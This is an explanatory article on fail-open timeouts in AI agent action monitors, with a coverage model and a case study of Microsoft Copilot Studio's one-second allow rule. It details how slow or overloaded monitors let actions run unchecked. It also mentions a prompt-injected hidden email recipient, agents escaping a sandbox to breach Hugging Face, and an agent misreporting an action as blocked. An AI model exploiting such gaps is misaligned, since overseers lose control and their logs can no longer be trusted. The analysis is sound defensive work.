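# Fail-open timeouts in AI action monitors

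## What happens when a monitor does not answer in time

An AI action monitor is a program that checks what an agent is about to do while the agent waits for an answer. Under a fail-open timeout, the action goes ahead unchecked if no answer comes within a fixed time.

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task as well as talk about it. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* explains that people use agents for routine work that would otherwise take up human time. The model produces only text, so to act, it writes a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool (send an email, run a command, edit a file) and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the message and carries it out. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between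 November 2024 and February 2026, tools that directly edit files, run code or move money grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

An action monitor is a program, model or service that reviews an agent's proposed action, such as a tool call, before it runs and returns allow or block. It can be a list of rules, a second language model, a security company's remote service, or a hook, meaning a customer's own script or web address that the agent product calls at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, justifies checking actions at this point on the grounds that written instructions to a model can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the place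 of enforcement determines which operations are visible and which effects a check can block, so a monitor that sees only tool calls may miss what an approved script does once it is running.

### The path of one tool call

For example, an employee might ask an AI agent in a company's customer service department to send a customer her file. The agent might then prepare an email with the file attached but add a hidden recipient outside the company, because a document it read earlier contained a planted instruction to do so. Microsoft uses a similar case, without the attachment, in the developer documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. The documentation includes samples of the messages that the agent and the monitor exchange.

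1. The agent writes a tool call with the tool's name, the customer's address, the hidden address and the file. Nothing has left the company yet.
2. The software that runs the agent holds the call and sends the monitor a request. In Microsoft's format this carries the user's message, recent conversation, the agent's explanation for choosing the tool, results from earlier tools and the exact inputs. The monitor may use only part of it. The one in CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* receives all of this and analyses only the tool's name and inputs.
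3. The agent waits. The request crosses a network, perhaps stands in a queue, and then the monitor has to compute. The longest time the software will wait is the latency budget, or timeout.
4. Either a verdict arrives (the monitor's answer on this one action) or the budget runs out. In Microsoft's sample the verdict is a block, and the reason attached to it is a noncompliant address in the BCC field. If the budget runs out first, the software applies its timeout policy.
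5. The email goes out, or it doesn't.

Some systems allow more than two answers at step 4. A hook in GitHub's Copilot can return "ask", which asks the user to decide. The monitor in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, can send corrective feedback so the agent tries again, and it alerts a person once the retries run out.

At step 5, according to Microsoft, the agent stops and notifies the user after a block, but carries on with no visible effect after an approval. If a product treats a timeout as approval, the employee therefore cannot tell a checked email from an unchecked one.

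### Why there is a limit at all

Monitors often answer quickly but are sometimes very slow. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), gives a time of roughly 15 to 40 milliseconds per check for a lightweight detector and under 90 for a dedicated moderation classifier. But a language model used as a guard has its own start-up delays and queues, so a minority of its answers take far longer than the typical one. An earlier post on the same blog, tianpan.co (2026), describes a product that took 1.4 seconds to answer in testing. Real users waited 3.8 seconds at the median, and one in twenty waited more than nine. The post attributes the delay to safety checks run one after another.

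Monitoring delays add up faster for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot user waits once per reply, but an agent may make forty tool calls in sequence to finish a single task. Half a second of checking per call adds 20 seconds to that task, and five seconds per call adds more than three minutes. If the monitor hangs and there is no time limit, the agent waits indefinitely, and the employee sees a frozen screen without even a refusal to act on.

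Limiting the wait may also improve safety by keeping a check in use that people would otherwise switch off. OpenAI, describing an automated code reviewer it built, warns that users will bypass a defence that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". The warning is plausible, but it is a design principle, not a measured result.

Refusing the email after one second ends the wait, and so does sending it, so none of this determines which the system should do when the limit is reached.

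Delay and missed checks often affect different people. Delay affects the employee, the company that wants its agent to be fast, and the vendor that sells the agent. A missed check puts at risk the customer whose file is in the attachment, who probably doesn't know the agent exists, and the security staff who would have to answer for a leak. Users notice delay on every call and complain the same day. A missed check does damage only when a bad action coincides with a slow monitor, and sometimes nobody notices the damage. Most of the pressure on the time limit will therefore probably come from the people affected by delay. The monitor's maker may also have no say in the limit; CrowdStrike describes a response limit that Copilot Studio imposes on it.

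### Four timeout policies

Suppose the budget has run out and the email is still on hold.

Under a *fail-open* policy, the action runs if no verdict arrives in time. The email leaves with the file, and both recipients get it.

Under a *fail-closed* policy, the software refuses the action, so neither the hidden recipient nor the customer gets the email. It also refuses every ordinary email that the agent tries to send during the same slow minute.

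A *fail-degraded* policy falls back on a simpler check or runs the action in a restricted form. tianpan.co suggests pattern matching, stored verdicts for repeated requests, or a smaller classifier on the same machine. For the email, a list of permitted recipient domains would catch the outside address almost instantly. It would miss the wrong customer's file going to a legitimate address, because noticing that mistake takes some understanding of the conversation. The restricted form might be sending the same message to the customer alone, without the attachment.

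With *escalate-on-timeout*, the action waits while the decision passes to a person or a second reviewer. The employee sees the draft and can spot the extra address. OpenAI describes a monitor for long sessions that can pause the agent and alert the user, who may then let the work continue. Suspicious activity triggers that pause, but a timeout could trigger the same handover. Somebody has to be present to respond, so escalation needs its own fallback. When Copilot runs in the cloud with no user to answer, for example, GitHub treats "ask" as "deny". Escalation also needs people with attention to spare. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day.

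A system with a time limit has a timeout policy even if nobody chose one. According to a post on tianpan.co, error-handling code usually determines the policy. The system is fail-open if the code catches the failure, logs it and continues, and fail-closed if the code turns every abnormal reply into a refusal. The post adds that almost no team can say which policy it runs. This is one engineer's impression, though the mechanism is plausible.

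### A block, an error and a silence

An approval may not arrive because the monitor returned a block, because it crashed or returned an error, or because it is slow. Only a block is a judgement about the email.

An error indicates that no check took place and that none is coming, so the software can retry at once or use a fallback. A timeout is much less informative, because the monitor could have crashed, be overloaded, or be ten milliseconds away from returning a block. A crash produces an error if it closes the connection and a timeout if it leaves the connection open. A product that treats errors and timeouts differently may therefore send or refuse the same email depending on whether the crash closed the connection.

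Products handle timeouts differently. The software company TrueFoundry treats a timeout as a monitor error and offers three modes. "Enforce" blocks the action on a violation or an error, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but allows the action if the monitor has an error, and "Audit" only keeps a log. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials in Codex, its coding agent, and correctly tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe, though it does not prove the action safe either.

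A table in Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide published by the software company Splunk, recommends failing closed "for safety" when a monitor times out or hits a system error. The same table recommends failing open and raising an alert when a monitor exceeds its 200-millisecond budget. Unless the timeout and the budget are separate limits, a check for personal data that takes 250 milliseconds over the customer's file would fall under both instructions, which contradict each other.

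A fail-open timeout has no effect when the monitor answers in time, even if the answer is wrong. A post on tianpan.co cites research in which attackers inserted strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, wrongly flag over 97% of the requests containing them. The post presents this as a weakness of fail-closed systems, but a system with a fail-open timeout would have refused those requests too, because the classifier did answer.

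### How a log can show a block that never happened

When a time limit expires, the agent's software stops waiting, but the monitor often keeps working. Suppose the limit is one second and the monitor needs 1.4. The email goes out at one second. At 1.4 seconds the monitor finds the hidden address, returns a block and writes "blocked" in its own log. This is a late verdict, which arrives after the timeout and no longer decides whether the action runs. The monitor's log accurately records its verdict, but the mail server's log shows that the message was delivered.

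Anyone who reads only the monitor's log will count the leak as prevented. Microsoft recommends using logs to evaluate an external monitor's performance, which requires the log to record the verdict, when it arrived, and whether the action ran. tianpan.co also recommends making every timeout bypass an event that staff count and can set an alert on.

This kind of confusion can also occur without a timeout. A user of Archestra, whose software applies policies to agents' tool calls, complained that an agent had reported an action as blocked by policy after it had already created the item on GitHub. The user thought the policy had withheld only the tool's result, after the action ran. A member of the Archestra team suspected that a small model had misread the item's text.

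### Checks before the action and checks after it

Many systems that companies call monitoring only read a record of what the agent did and never hold an action back. Akka's *How do you stop an agent before it acts?*, a vendor's guide, says that a check outside the execution path receives a copy of an action that has already run, so it can only raise an alert or open a ticket.

OpenAI mostly monitors its own agents by reviewing their actions afterward. In March 2026, the system reviewed coding sessions after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By late October, reviews of internal coding agents ran at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condensed its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. These reviews need no timeout policy because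 no action is held until they finish. If a review is slow, people learn of the problem later.

How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the point when they had breached Hugging Face's systems. A check that runs half an hour behind can still prevent the worst step in a long sequence, but it can't stop a single email, because the file reaches the stranger's inbox within seconds.

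An intermediate design starts the check and the agent at the same time. SkillShield's *The Guardrail Model* describes this as the default for some checks in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, with a blocking mode as the alternative. In the parallel mode, the agent may act before the check has finished. This is in effect a fail-open timeout with no set length, because the monitor has only until the agent's first action to respond.

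Under blocking oversight, an action cannot run until a verdict permits it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a simple case, a rule that held back any call that would change data until a verification step had succeeded. None of 467 such calls ran before verification, compared with 4.3% for the same agent without the rule. The agent completed about as many tasks with the rule as without it (49.0% and 46.2%, a difference within the noise). The rule was a fixed condition at the agent's own boundary, so the experiment provides little evidence about a monitor whose verdict must come from a slow model or across a network.

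A remote monitor with a fail-open timeout does not meet the strict definition, because some actions run without a verdict. How far it falls short depends on coverage, the share of reviewed actions whose verdict arrives within the latency budget. When coverage is high, the monitor decides nearly every case. Oversight becomes nominal at low coverage, because the monitor, though installed and switched on, seldom decides whether an action runs. It still receives every request and may still log many verdicts.

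## How a shorter timeout turns a blocking check into a nominal one

Coverage depends on how a monitor's review times compare with the time limit. Under a fail-open policy, a short limit can therefore remove most of the monitor's control over an agent without making its verdicts less accurate.

### Coverage and the share of harmful actions stopped

Review time runs from the moment the agent's software sends a request to the moment the verdict arrives. It includes network delay, any time spent in a queue and the monitor's own computation. Coverage, F(T), is the probability that review time is at most the timeout, T. Recall, r, is the share of harmful actions that the monitor blocks when its verdict arrives in time.

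A harmful action gets a timely verdict with probability F(T), and the monitor then blocks it with probability r. If the verdict is late, a fail-open system runs the action, so:

Share of harmful actions stopped under fail-open = r × F(T)

A fail-closed system also refuses every action whose verdict is late, which adds the probability of a late verdict:

Share of harmful actions stopped under fail-closed = r × F(T) + 1 − F(T)

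Shortening the timeout T therefore makes a fail-open system allow more actions and a fail-closed system block more. As T approaches zero, the fail-open system allows every action, while the fail-closed system blocks them all, including the agent's useful work.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose review times follow a lognormal distribution, which suits times that cluster around a typical value but occasionally run much longer. The median is 0.8 seconds, the spread (sigma) is 0.6, and r is 0.9. Coverage is then Φ((ln T − ln 0.8) / 0.6), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. For a two-second timeout, z is about 1.53 and coverage is about 94%.

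| Timeout | Coverage | Harmful actions stopped, fail-open | Harmful actions stopped, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 s | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| 1 s | 65% | 58% | 94% |
| 0.5 s | 22% | 20% | 98% |

At half a second, the fail-closed system also refuses 78% of ordinary actions merely because their verdicts are late.

Cutting the timeout from five seconds to three reduces coverage by just over one percentage point, but cutting it from two seconds to one reduces it by 29 points. Coverage falls fastest when the timeout is near the monitor's typical review time, which is also where a product team that wants a fast agent is likely to set it. One second is a realistic timeout, since Microsoft's Copilot Studio waits that long and then allows the action.

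Even a small chance of a timeout adds up over a long task. If review times are independent, the chance that all 50 actions in a task are reviewed in time is F(T) to the power of 50, where F(T) is the chance that a single review finishes within the timeout T. With a five-second timeout, the chance that at least one action runs unreviewed is about 5%. With a two-second timeout, that chance is 96%, and about three of the 50 actions run unreviewed on average. With a one-second timeout, the average rises to about 18. Most of those actions will be harmless, but the monitor could not have blocked any that were not.

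An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because it runs the monitor over saved actions with no time limit. It measures r, which is 90% whether the live product waits five seconds or half a second.

### The same loss from less computing power

A company can lose the same coverage without touching the timeout if it gives the monitor less computing capacity. The simplest standard model of a queue, known as M/M/1, shows how. One server handles requests in order of arrival. Requests come at random, λ per second on average, and the server can complete μ per second on average, with handling times that vary at random (exponentially). As long as μ is larger than λ, the total time a request spends waiting and under review follows an exponential distribution with rate μ − λ, which gives:

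Coverage = 1 − exp(−(μ − λ)T)

Suppose agents send three requests a second and the timeout is one second. If the monitor can handle five requests a second, coverage is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. If the company cuts its capacity to 3.5 requests a second, coverage is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks in time (r = 0.9), the cut reduces the share of harmful actions stopped by a fail-open system from 78% to 35%.

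The 30% cut in capacity quadruples the average total time, from half a second to two seconds, even though the average handling time rises only from 0.2 seconds to about 0.29. Requests now spend most of their time in the queue. To get back to 86% coverage at the lower capacity, the company would have to raise the timeout to four seconds.

Growth in traffic has the same effect. If capacity stays at five requests a second, a rise in traffic from 3 to 4.5 requests a second brings coverage down to 39%. A monitor with enough capacity for an ordinary day may therefore lose most of its coverage on a busy one, without anyone deciding to weaken it. If requests arrive faster than the monitor can handle them, the queue keeps growing and coverage falls towards zero.

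The formula assumes that the monitor finishes every review, even after the timeout has passed. At 39% coverage, three in five verdicts come too late to block the action, so most of the computing goes into late reviews. The company could drop expired requests to free capacity for live ones, but it would lose the late verdicts, which can at least alert staff to an action that should not have run.

A fail-open timeout may also help keep the queue long. While an agent waits for a verdict, it sends no further requests, which eases the load on the monitor. If it proceeds after one second instead, it soon sends the next request.

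Real services usually have several servers and receive requests in bursts, so these percentages would not carry over exactly. But waiting times in queues generally rise sharply as a server nears full load.

### When average coverage overstates protection

The calculations so far have assumed that harmful actions take as long to review as harmless ones. Nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, so average coverage mostly describes those, but protection depends only on coverage of the harmful ones. If F_h(T) is that coverage, a fail-open system stops a fraction r × F_h(T) of the harm.

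Harmful actions may well take longer to review if they are more complex. A monitor has more to read in a long script than in a one-line command. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found that complexity clearly affected review time even in a monitor made of fixed rules. Their simulated agent planned medical evacuations, and review times fell into two clusters. Calls that needed only a table lookup took about 1.4 microseconds (millionths of a second). Calls that changed a route or the location of a patient's record took several times longer, because the monitor had to compute which places had become reachable. The experiment did not compare harmful calls with harmless ones.

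In the lognormal example, suppose harmful actions take twice as long to review, with a median of 1.6 seconds. Doubling the review time has the same effect as halving the timeout. With a two-second limit, average coverage would still be close to 94% if harmful actions were rare, but coverage of the harmful ones would be 65%. The system would stop 58% of them instead of 84%.

The bias could be in the opposite direction, because a blatant violation may be quick to recognise. To find out, a company would have to record review times separately for actions its staff have judged harmful. This requires many examples, and such actions are rare. The content under review can also affect how long the review takes.

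Recall may also change with the timeout. If the monitor judges easy cases fastest, most of the cases it finishes within a short timeout will be easy, and r among them may be higher than 90%. The higher recall adds little protection, because the difficult cases then run without a verdict.

The 50-action calculation assumed that timeouts are independent, which is probably wrong for a monitor that slows down under load, because a slow minute delays every request in that minute. In an extreme case with 94% coverage, the monitor would review all 50 actions in time in 94% of tasks and none in the other 6%. The chance that a task includes at least one unreviewed action would then be 6%, compared with 96% under independence. The average number of unreviewed actions would be the same, but they would all fall in the 6% of tasks that had no oversight.

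### How long reviews take in practice

Monitors made of fixed rules are very fast when they run on the same machine as the agent. In the evacuation scenario, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues built took a median of 4.9 microseconds per review and finished 99% of reviews within 13.3 microseconds. They replayed each recorded sequence of calls 1,000 times on an Apple M4 Pro laptop chip, for 65,000 measurements. The monitor ran inside the same program as the agent's software, and the times don't include any network or language model delays.

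Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026), in *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, timed a filter that searches an agent's text for passwords, account numbers and similar secrets before a model reads it. The filter took about 240 microseconds on average, and 99% of runs finished within 403 microseconds. The test used 10,000 single-threaded runs and a stand-in for the language model, so it also leaves out the network and competing traffic.

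A check can even shorten a task. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that compares each tool call with formal rules, such as a requirement that the agent confirm no flight has been flown before it cancels a reservation. They describe the time the monitor adds as negligible compared with the time the language model takes. In an airline customer-service benchmark with GPT-5.4-mini, the median step took about one second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. They attribute the difference to early blocks, which spared the agent long attempts to recover from its mistakes.

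One second is about 4,000 times the secrets filter's average run time and about 200,000 times the median review time in the evacuation scenario. If a rule-based monitor misses a one-second limit in a real product, the likely causes are the network, a queue or a crash.

Monitors that rely on a language model are much slower. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six safety systems on an agent that performs household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o as its planner. They measured the time each safety system added over a whole task, leaving out the planner and the simulator:

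| Safety system | How it decides | Average time per safe task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a small specialised model per check | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | A language model adapts rules to the scene | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | Several model calls debate the instruction | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every small action | 22.81 s |

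These are times per task, so a single RoboSafe check takes less than 22.81 seconds. MADRA reviews the instruction before the agent starts planning, so its 9.72 seconds are closer to the wait for one verdict. A debate of that length would almost never finish within a one-second budget. The small models would probably finish in time, at least on a machine without a queue.

Coverage depends on the whole spread of review times, so it can't be calculated from averages alone. He et al. reported both the median and the slowest 1% of times, though for the model that writes the agent's plan rather than for a monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini, the median planning time per turn of conversation was 0.53 seconds, but one turn in a hundred took at least 7.95 seconds, 15 times the median. With Claude Opus 4.6, the median was 2.67 seconds and one turn in a hundred took at least 7.84 seconds, about three times the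 median. A plan is usually longer than a verdict, so these times may not match a monitor's, but they show how much the spread can differ between models.

In the lognormal example, the 99th percentile is about four times the median. If it were 15 times the same 0.8-second median, coverage at a five-second timeout would drop from 99.9% to about 94%, and the chance that at least one of 50 actions runs unreviewed would rise from 5% to about 95%. A team that knows only its monitor's median response time therefore cannot tell whether a five-second timeout is long enough.

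### Choosing a faster, less accurate monitor

When a monitor is too slow for its timeout, a team can replace it with a smaller one. This raises F(T), the share of requests answered in time, but usually lowers r, the share of harmful actions the monitor catches when it does answer. Suppose a small model answers 99% of requests within half a second but catches only 60% of harmful actions. Under fail-open, it stops about 59% of them at every timeout in the table. The larger monitor stops far more at two seconds (84%), about the same at one second (58%), and far fewer at half a second (20%).

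In a fail-closed system with a one-second timeout, the larger monitor stops 94% of harmful actions and the small one about 60%, because the late verdicts that weakened the larger monitor under fail-open now count as refusals. The reason to switch would be to avoid refusing 35% of ordinary actions only because their verdicts are late.

Wang and colleagues also measured how many harmful instructions each system let through, averaged over five kinds of attack. The small specialised models missed between 33% and 66%, depending on the model, what it could see and when it checked. MADRA, which uses a slow debate, missed 22%, and RoboSafe, the slowest system, missed 7%. On these figures the faster systems were less accurate, but RoboSafe also stopped 91% of safe instructions, so part of its success came from blocking nearly everything. RoboGuard took 7.59 seconds and still missed 82%, slightly more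 than AgentSpec, which missed 80% with near-instant rules. The systems differ in design as well as size, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a smaller model.

Switching to a small monitor also hides the weakness from staff who count timeouts. They will see very few, so coverage will look excellent. Harmful actions will instead get through because the monitor wrongly approves them, and only a test of its accuracy will find them.

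### Fail-open certificate checks in web browsers

Web browsers used a fail-open check for many years. When someone opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. The certificate authority that issued it can revoke it early, for example because a thief has stolen the key. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the authority about each certificate while the user waits for the page. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, handled about 340 billion of these requests a month at the peak in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

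If an OCSP check gets no answer, a browser can reject the certificate ("hard-fail", or fail-closed) or accept it ("soft-fail", or fail-open). Firefox accepted ordinary certificates by default in this case. This was deliberate, as a Firefox test for OCSP timeouts, listed in the source-code index Searchfox, checks that the connection ends under hard-fail and succeeds otherwise.

Firefox's developers then shortened the fail-open limit in steps, using measurements of coverage. In *reduce default OCSP timeouts*, Viecco (2013) proposed cutting it from ten seconds to three. On desktops, three seconds covered 95% of the checks that eventually succeeded and two seconds covered 90%. On phones, the figures were 90% and 85%. True coverage was lower, since these percentages leave out checks that never succeeded. The change came in version 27, according to Mozilla's *CA/History of Revocation Checking*,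 and hard-fail checks kept their ten-second limit. This is expected, because a shorter hard-fail limit produces error pages that users complain about, while a shorter soft-fail limit only makes pages load sooner.

A few years later, the developer keeler tried a one-second timeout in Nightly, Firefox's test version (*set OCSP soft timeout to 1 second on Nightly*). By then about 90% of requests succeeded within that time. In *Disable OCSP fetching for domain-validated certificates on nightly*, jcj put the speed gain at a disappointing 2% or so and proposed to stop making the requests for domain-validated certificates, the basic kind that confirms only control of a web address. The change took effect in Nightly. Firefox was then the only major browser that still made these checks by default.

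Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome, had already argued that the checks were worthless. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, he compared them to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A stolen certificate is useful only to someone who can intercept the victim's connection to the website. Such an attacker can usually also block the browser's request to the certificate authority, and the browser accepts the certificate when it gets no answer. Average coverage might be 95%, but coverage during an attack (F_h in the earlier notation) would be close to zero.

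In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley gave the browser makers' reasons for tolerating missing answers, and he did not conclude that browsers should fail closed. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often require guests to log in on a secure page while blocking everything else, including the certificate authority. Requests also fail at random. If every browser insisted on an answer, anyone who took down one authority's servers could make many websites unreachable. The checks were also slow. In 2012, a successful one took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, so a minority must have been very slow.

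He made an exception for signed programs that people receive by email. Someone who can email a malicious program usually cannot interfere with the recipient's connection to a certificate authority, so even a fail-open check makes the attack harder. His objection therefore applies fully only when whoever causes the harm can also block the check's answer. An AI agent that attaches the wrong customer's file by mistake cannot stop its monitor from answering, so r × F(T) is a fairer estimate than zero.

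The browser makers eventually removed the wait. Chrome began to download a list of important revocations with its regular updates and check certificates against its own copy. According to ImperialViolet, an attacker then has to block the updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking one request during the attack. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that the list held only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%.

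Mozilla's replacement for OCSP, CRLite, compresses all revocations of publicly logged certificates into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Desktop Firefox has used it since version 137, and Mozilla later prepared it for Android phones. The median OCSP request had delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. As CRLite took over 80% of the checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates.

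Certificate authorities were also withdrawing OCSP. Let's Encrypt switched its service off on 6 August 2025. Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because the authority could see from each request which website a person was visiting, and also cites operating cost. Google Trust Services gave customers who still depended on OCSP until 1 May 2026, according to its *October 2025* (2025). Let's Encrypt is also shortening the life of its certificates to 45 days, de Wet reports in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. That limits how long a stolen certificate stays useful even if nobody checks it, though Langley had suggested a life of only a few days.

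A check against a local list avoids the timeout problem because the answer is already on the machine. Answers are rarely missing, so a stricter policy is also easier to adopt. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* states that revocation should lead to hard-fail as far as possible. However, the local answer can be out of date. Firefox updates its list every 12 hours, so it can accept a certificate that an authority revoked an hour earlier.

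Only part of an agent monitor's work could be done in advance like this. Someone can list permitted email recipients or forbidden commands before the agent acts, just as they can list revoked certificates before the user opens a page. But whether a file belongs to the customer who asked for it depends on a conversation that has just taken place, so the monitor has to check this while the agent waits.

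## Microsoft Copilot Studio: one second, then the action is allowed

Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents, often without writing code, and connect them to email, customer records and internal documents. Since September 2025, a company has also been able to connect an action monitor, which Microsoft calls an external threat detection system. The monitor can be Microsoft's security product, Defender, a service from another security company, or a program the company wrote itself.

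The feature has taken longer to leave preview than Microsoft planned. Microsoft opened it for public testing on 4 September 2025. A notice to administrators that itelio reposted gave 10 December 2025 as the general release date, but Microsoft's release plan now gives June 2026. Microsoft's setup instructions still carry a prerelease label and a warning that preview features aren't meant for production use.

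### The request and the reply

The monitor is a web service that the agent's software calls each time the agent is about to use a tool. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, every request must include the user's message, the tool and its inputs. The chat history, the results of earlier tools and the agent's reason for choosing the tool are optional, so a monitor that relies on them may not receive them.

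The reply needs only one field, blockAction, which is true or false. The monitor can add a reason and a numeric code, but the documented format has no value that means "still checking". A monitor that detects something suspicious after 950 milliseconds and needs another half second to confirm it can't request more time. It has to block or allow the action based on what it has found so far, or miss the limit.

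The format also has no option between allowing and blocking. CrowdStrike warns customers that its rules for redacting sensitive data can't alter a Copilot Studio tool call, so they only report the problem and let the call through. *Control 1.8*, a guide to securing agents at financial firms, lists "warn" as a third possible answer, but Microsoft's reference doesn't include it.

Microsoft's descriptions differ on how often reviews happen. Its launch post describes an agent that sends its plan for review before starting work, while the developer documentation describes a separate call to the monitor before each tool runs. The request has a field that identifies a single step of a plan, which fits the second description. If that description is right, the monitor would get one second for each tool call.

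### The same verdict at 900 and at 1,100 milliseconds

Microsoft asks monitors to respond in less than 1,000 milliseconds. If no response arrives by then, the agent uses the tool as if the monitor had responded "allow".

In Microsoft's sample request, the agent is about to email a customer, with an unexpected second address in the BCC field. If the monitor returns a block after 900 milliseconds, nobody receives the email, but if the monitor is busier and takes 1,100 milliseconds, the agent will already have sent it to both addresses at 1,000 milliseconds. Microsoft doesn't describe what the agent does with a late reply, but a late block couldn't recall the email.

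A late verdict may still be useful. Every request identifies its conversation, so a monitor that records its verdicts could refuse the next tool call in the same conversation. This would help against an attack with several steps, such as searching for a file and then sending it, but not against one that needs only a single email.

The monitor probably has less than a full second for its analysis. Microsoft doesn't specify when the second starts, but the agent is what waits for the reply, so the limit presumably includes the time the request and reply take to cross the network. If the provider's servers are on another continent, that travel time would use up a noticeable part of the second.

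### Whether "Block the query" covers a slow monitor

When an administrator connects a monitor, the setup page offers a "Set error behavior" option. According to Microsoft, it determines what happens when the monitor "doesn't respond in time or responds with an error". The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". If this description is right, the administrator can switch the system from fail-open to fail-closed from one menu.

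A note a few lines further down the same page contradicts this. Microsoft writes there that an agent uses the tool if it has no decision after one second, and makes no exception for customers who chose to block. The developer documentation gives the same unconditional rule. The latest version of the setup page still contains both statements.

The note most likely describes the default and should also mention the alternative. The description of the option explicitly refers to late answers, and CrowdStrike tells its customers that after one second Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour they selected. CrowdStrike's account is some evidence because the company runs a monitor on this interface. But CrowdStrike may have taken the rule from Microsoft's page, and it doesn't describe testing it.

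The two readings lead to different results for the sample email:

| Verdict and time of arrival | Default setting | "Block the query", if it covers timeouts | "Block the query", if it covers only errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at 900 ms | Not sent | Not sent | Not sent |
| Block at 1,100 ms | Sent | Not sent | Sent |
| Allow at 1,100 ms | Sent | Not sent | Sent |

If "Block the query" covers only errors, it would stop the agent when the monitor crashes and returns an error, but the action would still go through when the monitor is slow or hangs, which is harder for an administrator to notice. GitHub Copilot's hooks make a similar distinction between errors and timeouts.

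A company could find out which reading is correct by connecting a test service that waits two seconds before it replies, selecting "Block the query", and checking whether the agent still uses a harmless tool. The service needs little code. *Microsoft External Threat Detection* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes a similar service, a short program that logs each request and always allows the action. The steps for registering the service with Microsoft take up more of the post than the program does.

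If a timeout blocks the action, one late verdict can end a whole task, because the agent stops after a block. Even if 99% of verdicts arrive in time, about one in ten tasks with ten tool calls would stop only because a verdict was late, assuming delays are independent.

*Control 1.8* recommends choosing by risk. It accepts the default for agents that help one employee with personal work, and recommends "Block the query" for agents that a team or the whole company uses. The advice is sensible, but *Control 1.8* describes the option as a response to an "unavailable" provider and doesn't specify whether that includes a slow one.

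### Who can change the rule

The company's Power Platform administrator, who manages Copilot Studio and related Microsoft products, decides whether to connect a monitor. The administrator can choose different monitors for different environments, the separate workspaces in which a company keeps its agents, and can disconnect any of them with a single setting. The administrator also chooses the error behaviour, but can't select which data the monitor receives, and the setup page has no field for the time limit. A company that considers one second too short can only look for a faster monitor or, if the error option works as described, block actions when the monitor answers late.

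The security provider controls how fast its service is and how much of each request it analyses. CrowdStrike's decision to examine only the tool's name and inputs probably saves time, but it prevents the monitor from comparing an email with what the user asked for.

A provider could also make its own service fail closed without Microsoft's help, by setting an internal deadline of, say, 800 milliseconds and returning a block if its analysis was still running. Copilot Studio would treat the block as an ordinary verdict, so the conflict in the documentation wouldn't matter. This wouldn't help if the service crashed or the network failed, because no block would reach the agent. The setup guides from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zenity, three security companies that offer monitors for Copilot Studio, don't mention such a deadline.

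Microsoft sets everything else: the one-second limit, the default, the format of the reply and the kinds of agent that get a review.

### Agents that skip review, and what the setup test checks

Copilot Studio sends actions for review only from agents that use generative orchestration, in which a language model chooses tools during the conversation. It skips "classic" agents, which follow conversation paths and action sequences that a person laid out in advance, so no error setting affects them. Classic agents are probably less risky because they can improvise less, but they can still send an email or change a record.

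The interface has a second address, /validate, which Copilot Studio calls during setup to check that the service is reachable and working. Microsoft specifies an empty request, and the service only has to reply that it is working. In *Microsoft External Threat Detection*, the code behind this address always returns "OK" without checking anything. A service can therefore pass validation even if it takes three seconds to review a real action.

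Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* gives customers a test phrase that always triggers a block when typed into an agent, and should do so "within a second". The test confirms that a block can reach the agent in time. But a fixed phrase may need much less analysis than a long email, and a single request doesn't show how the service performs under load.

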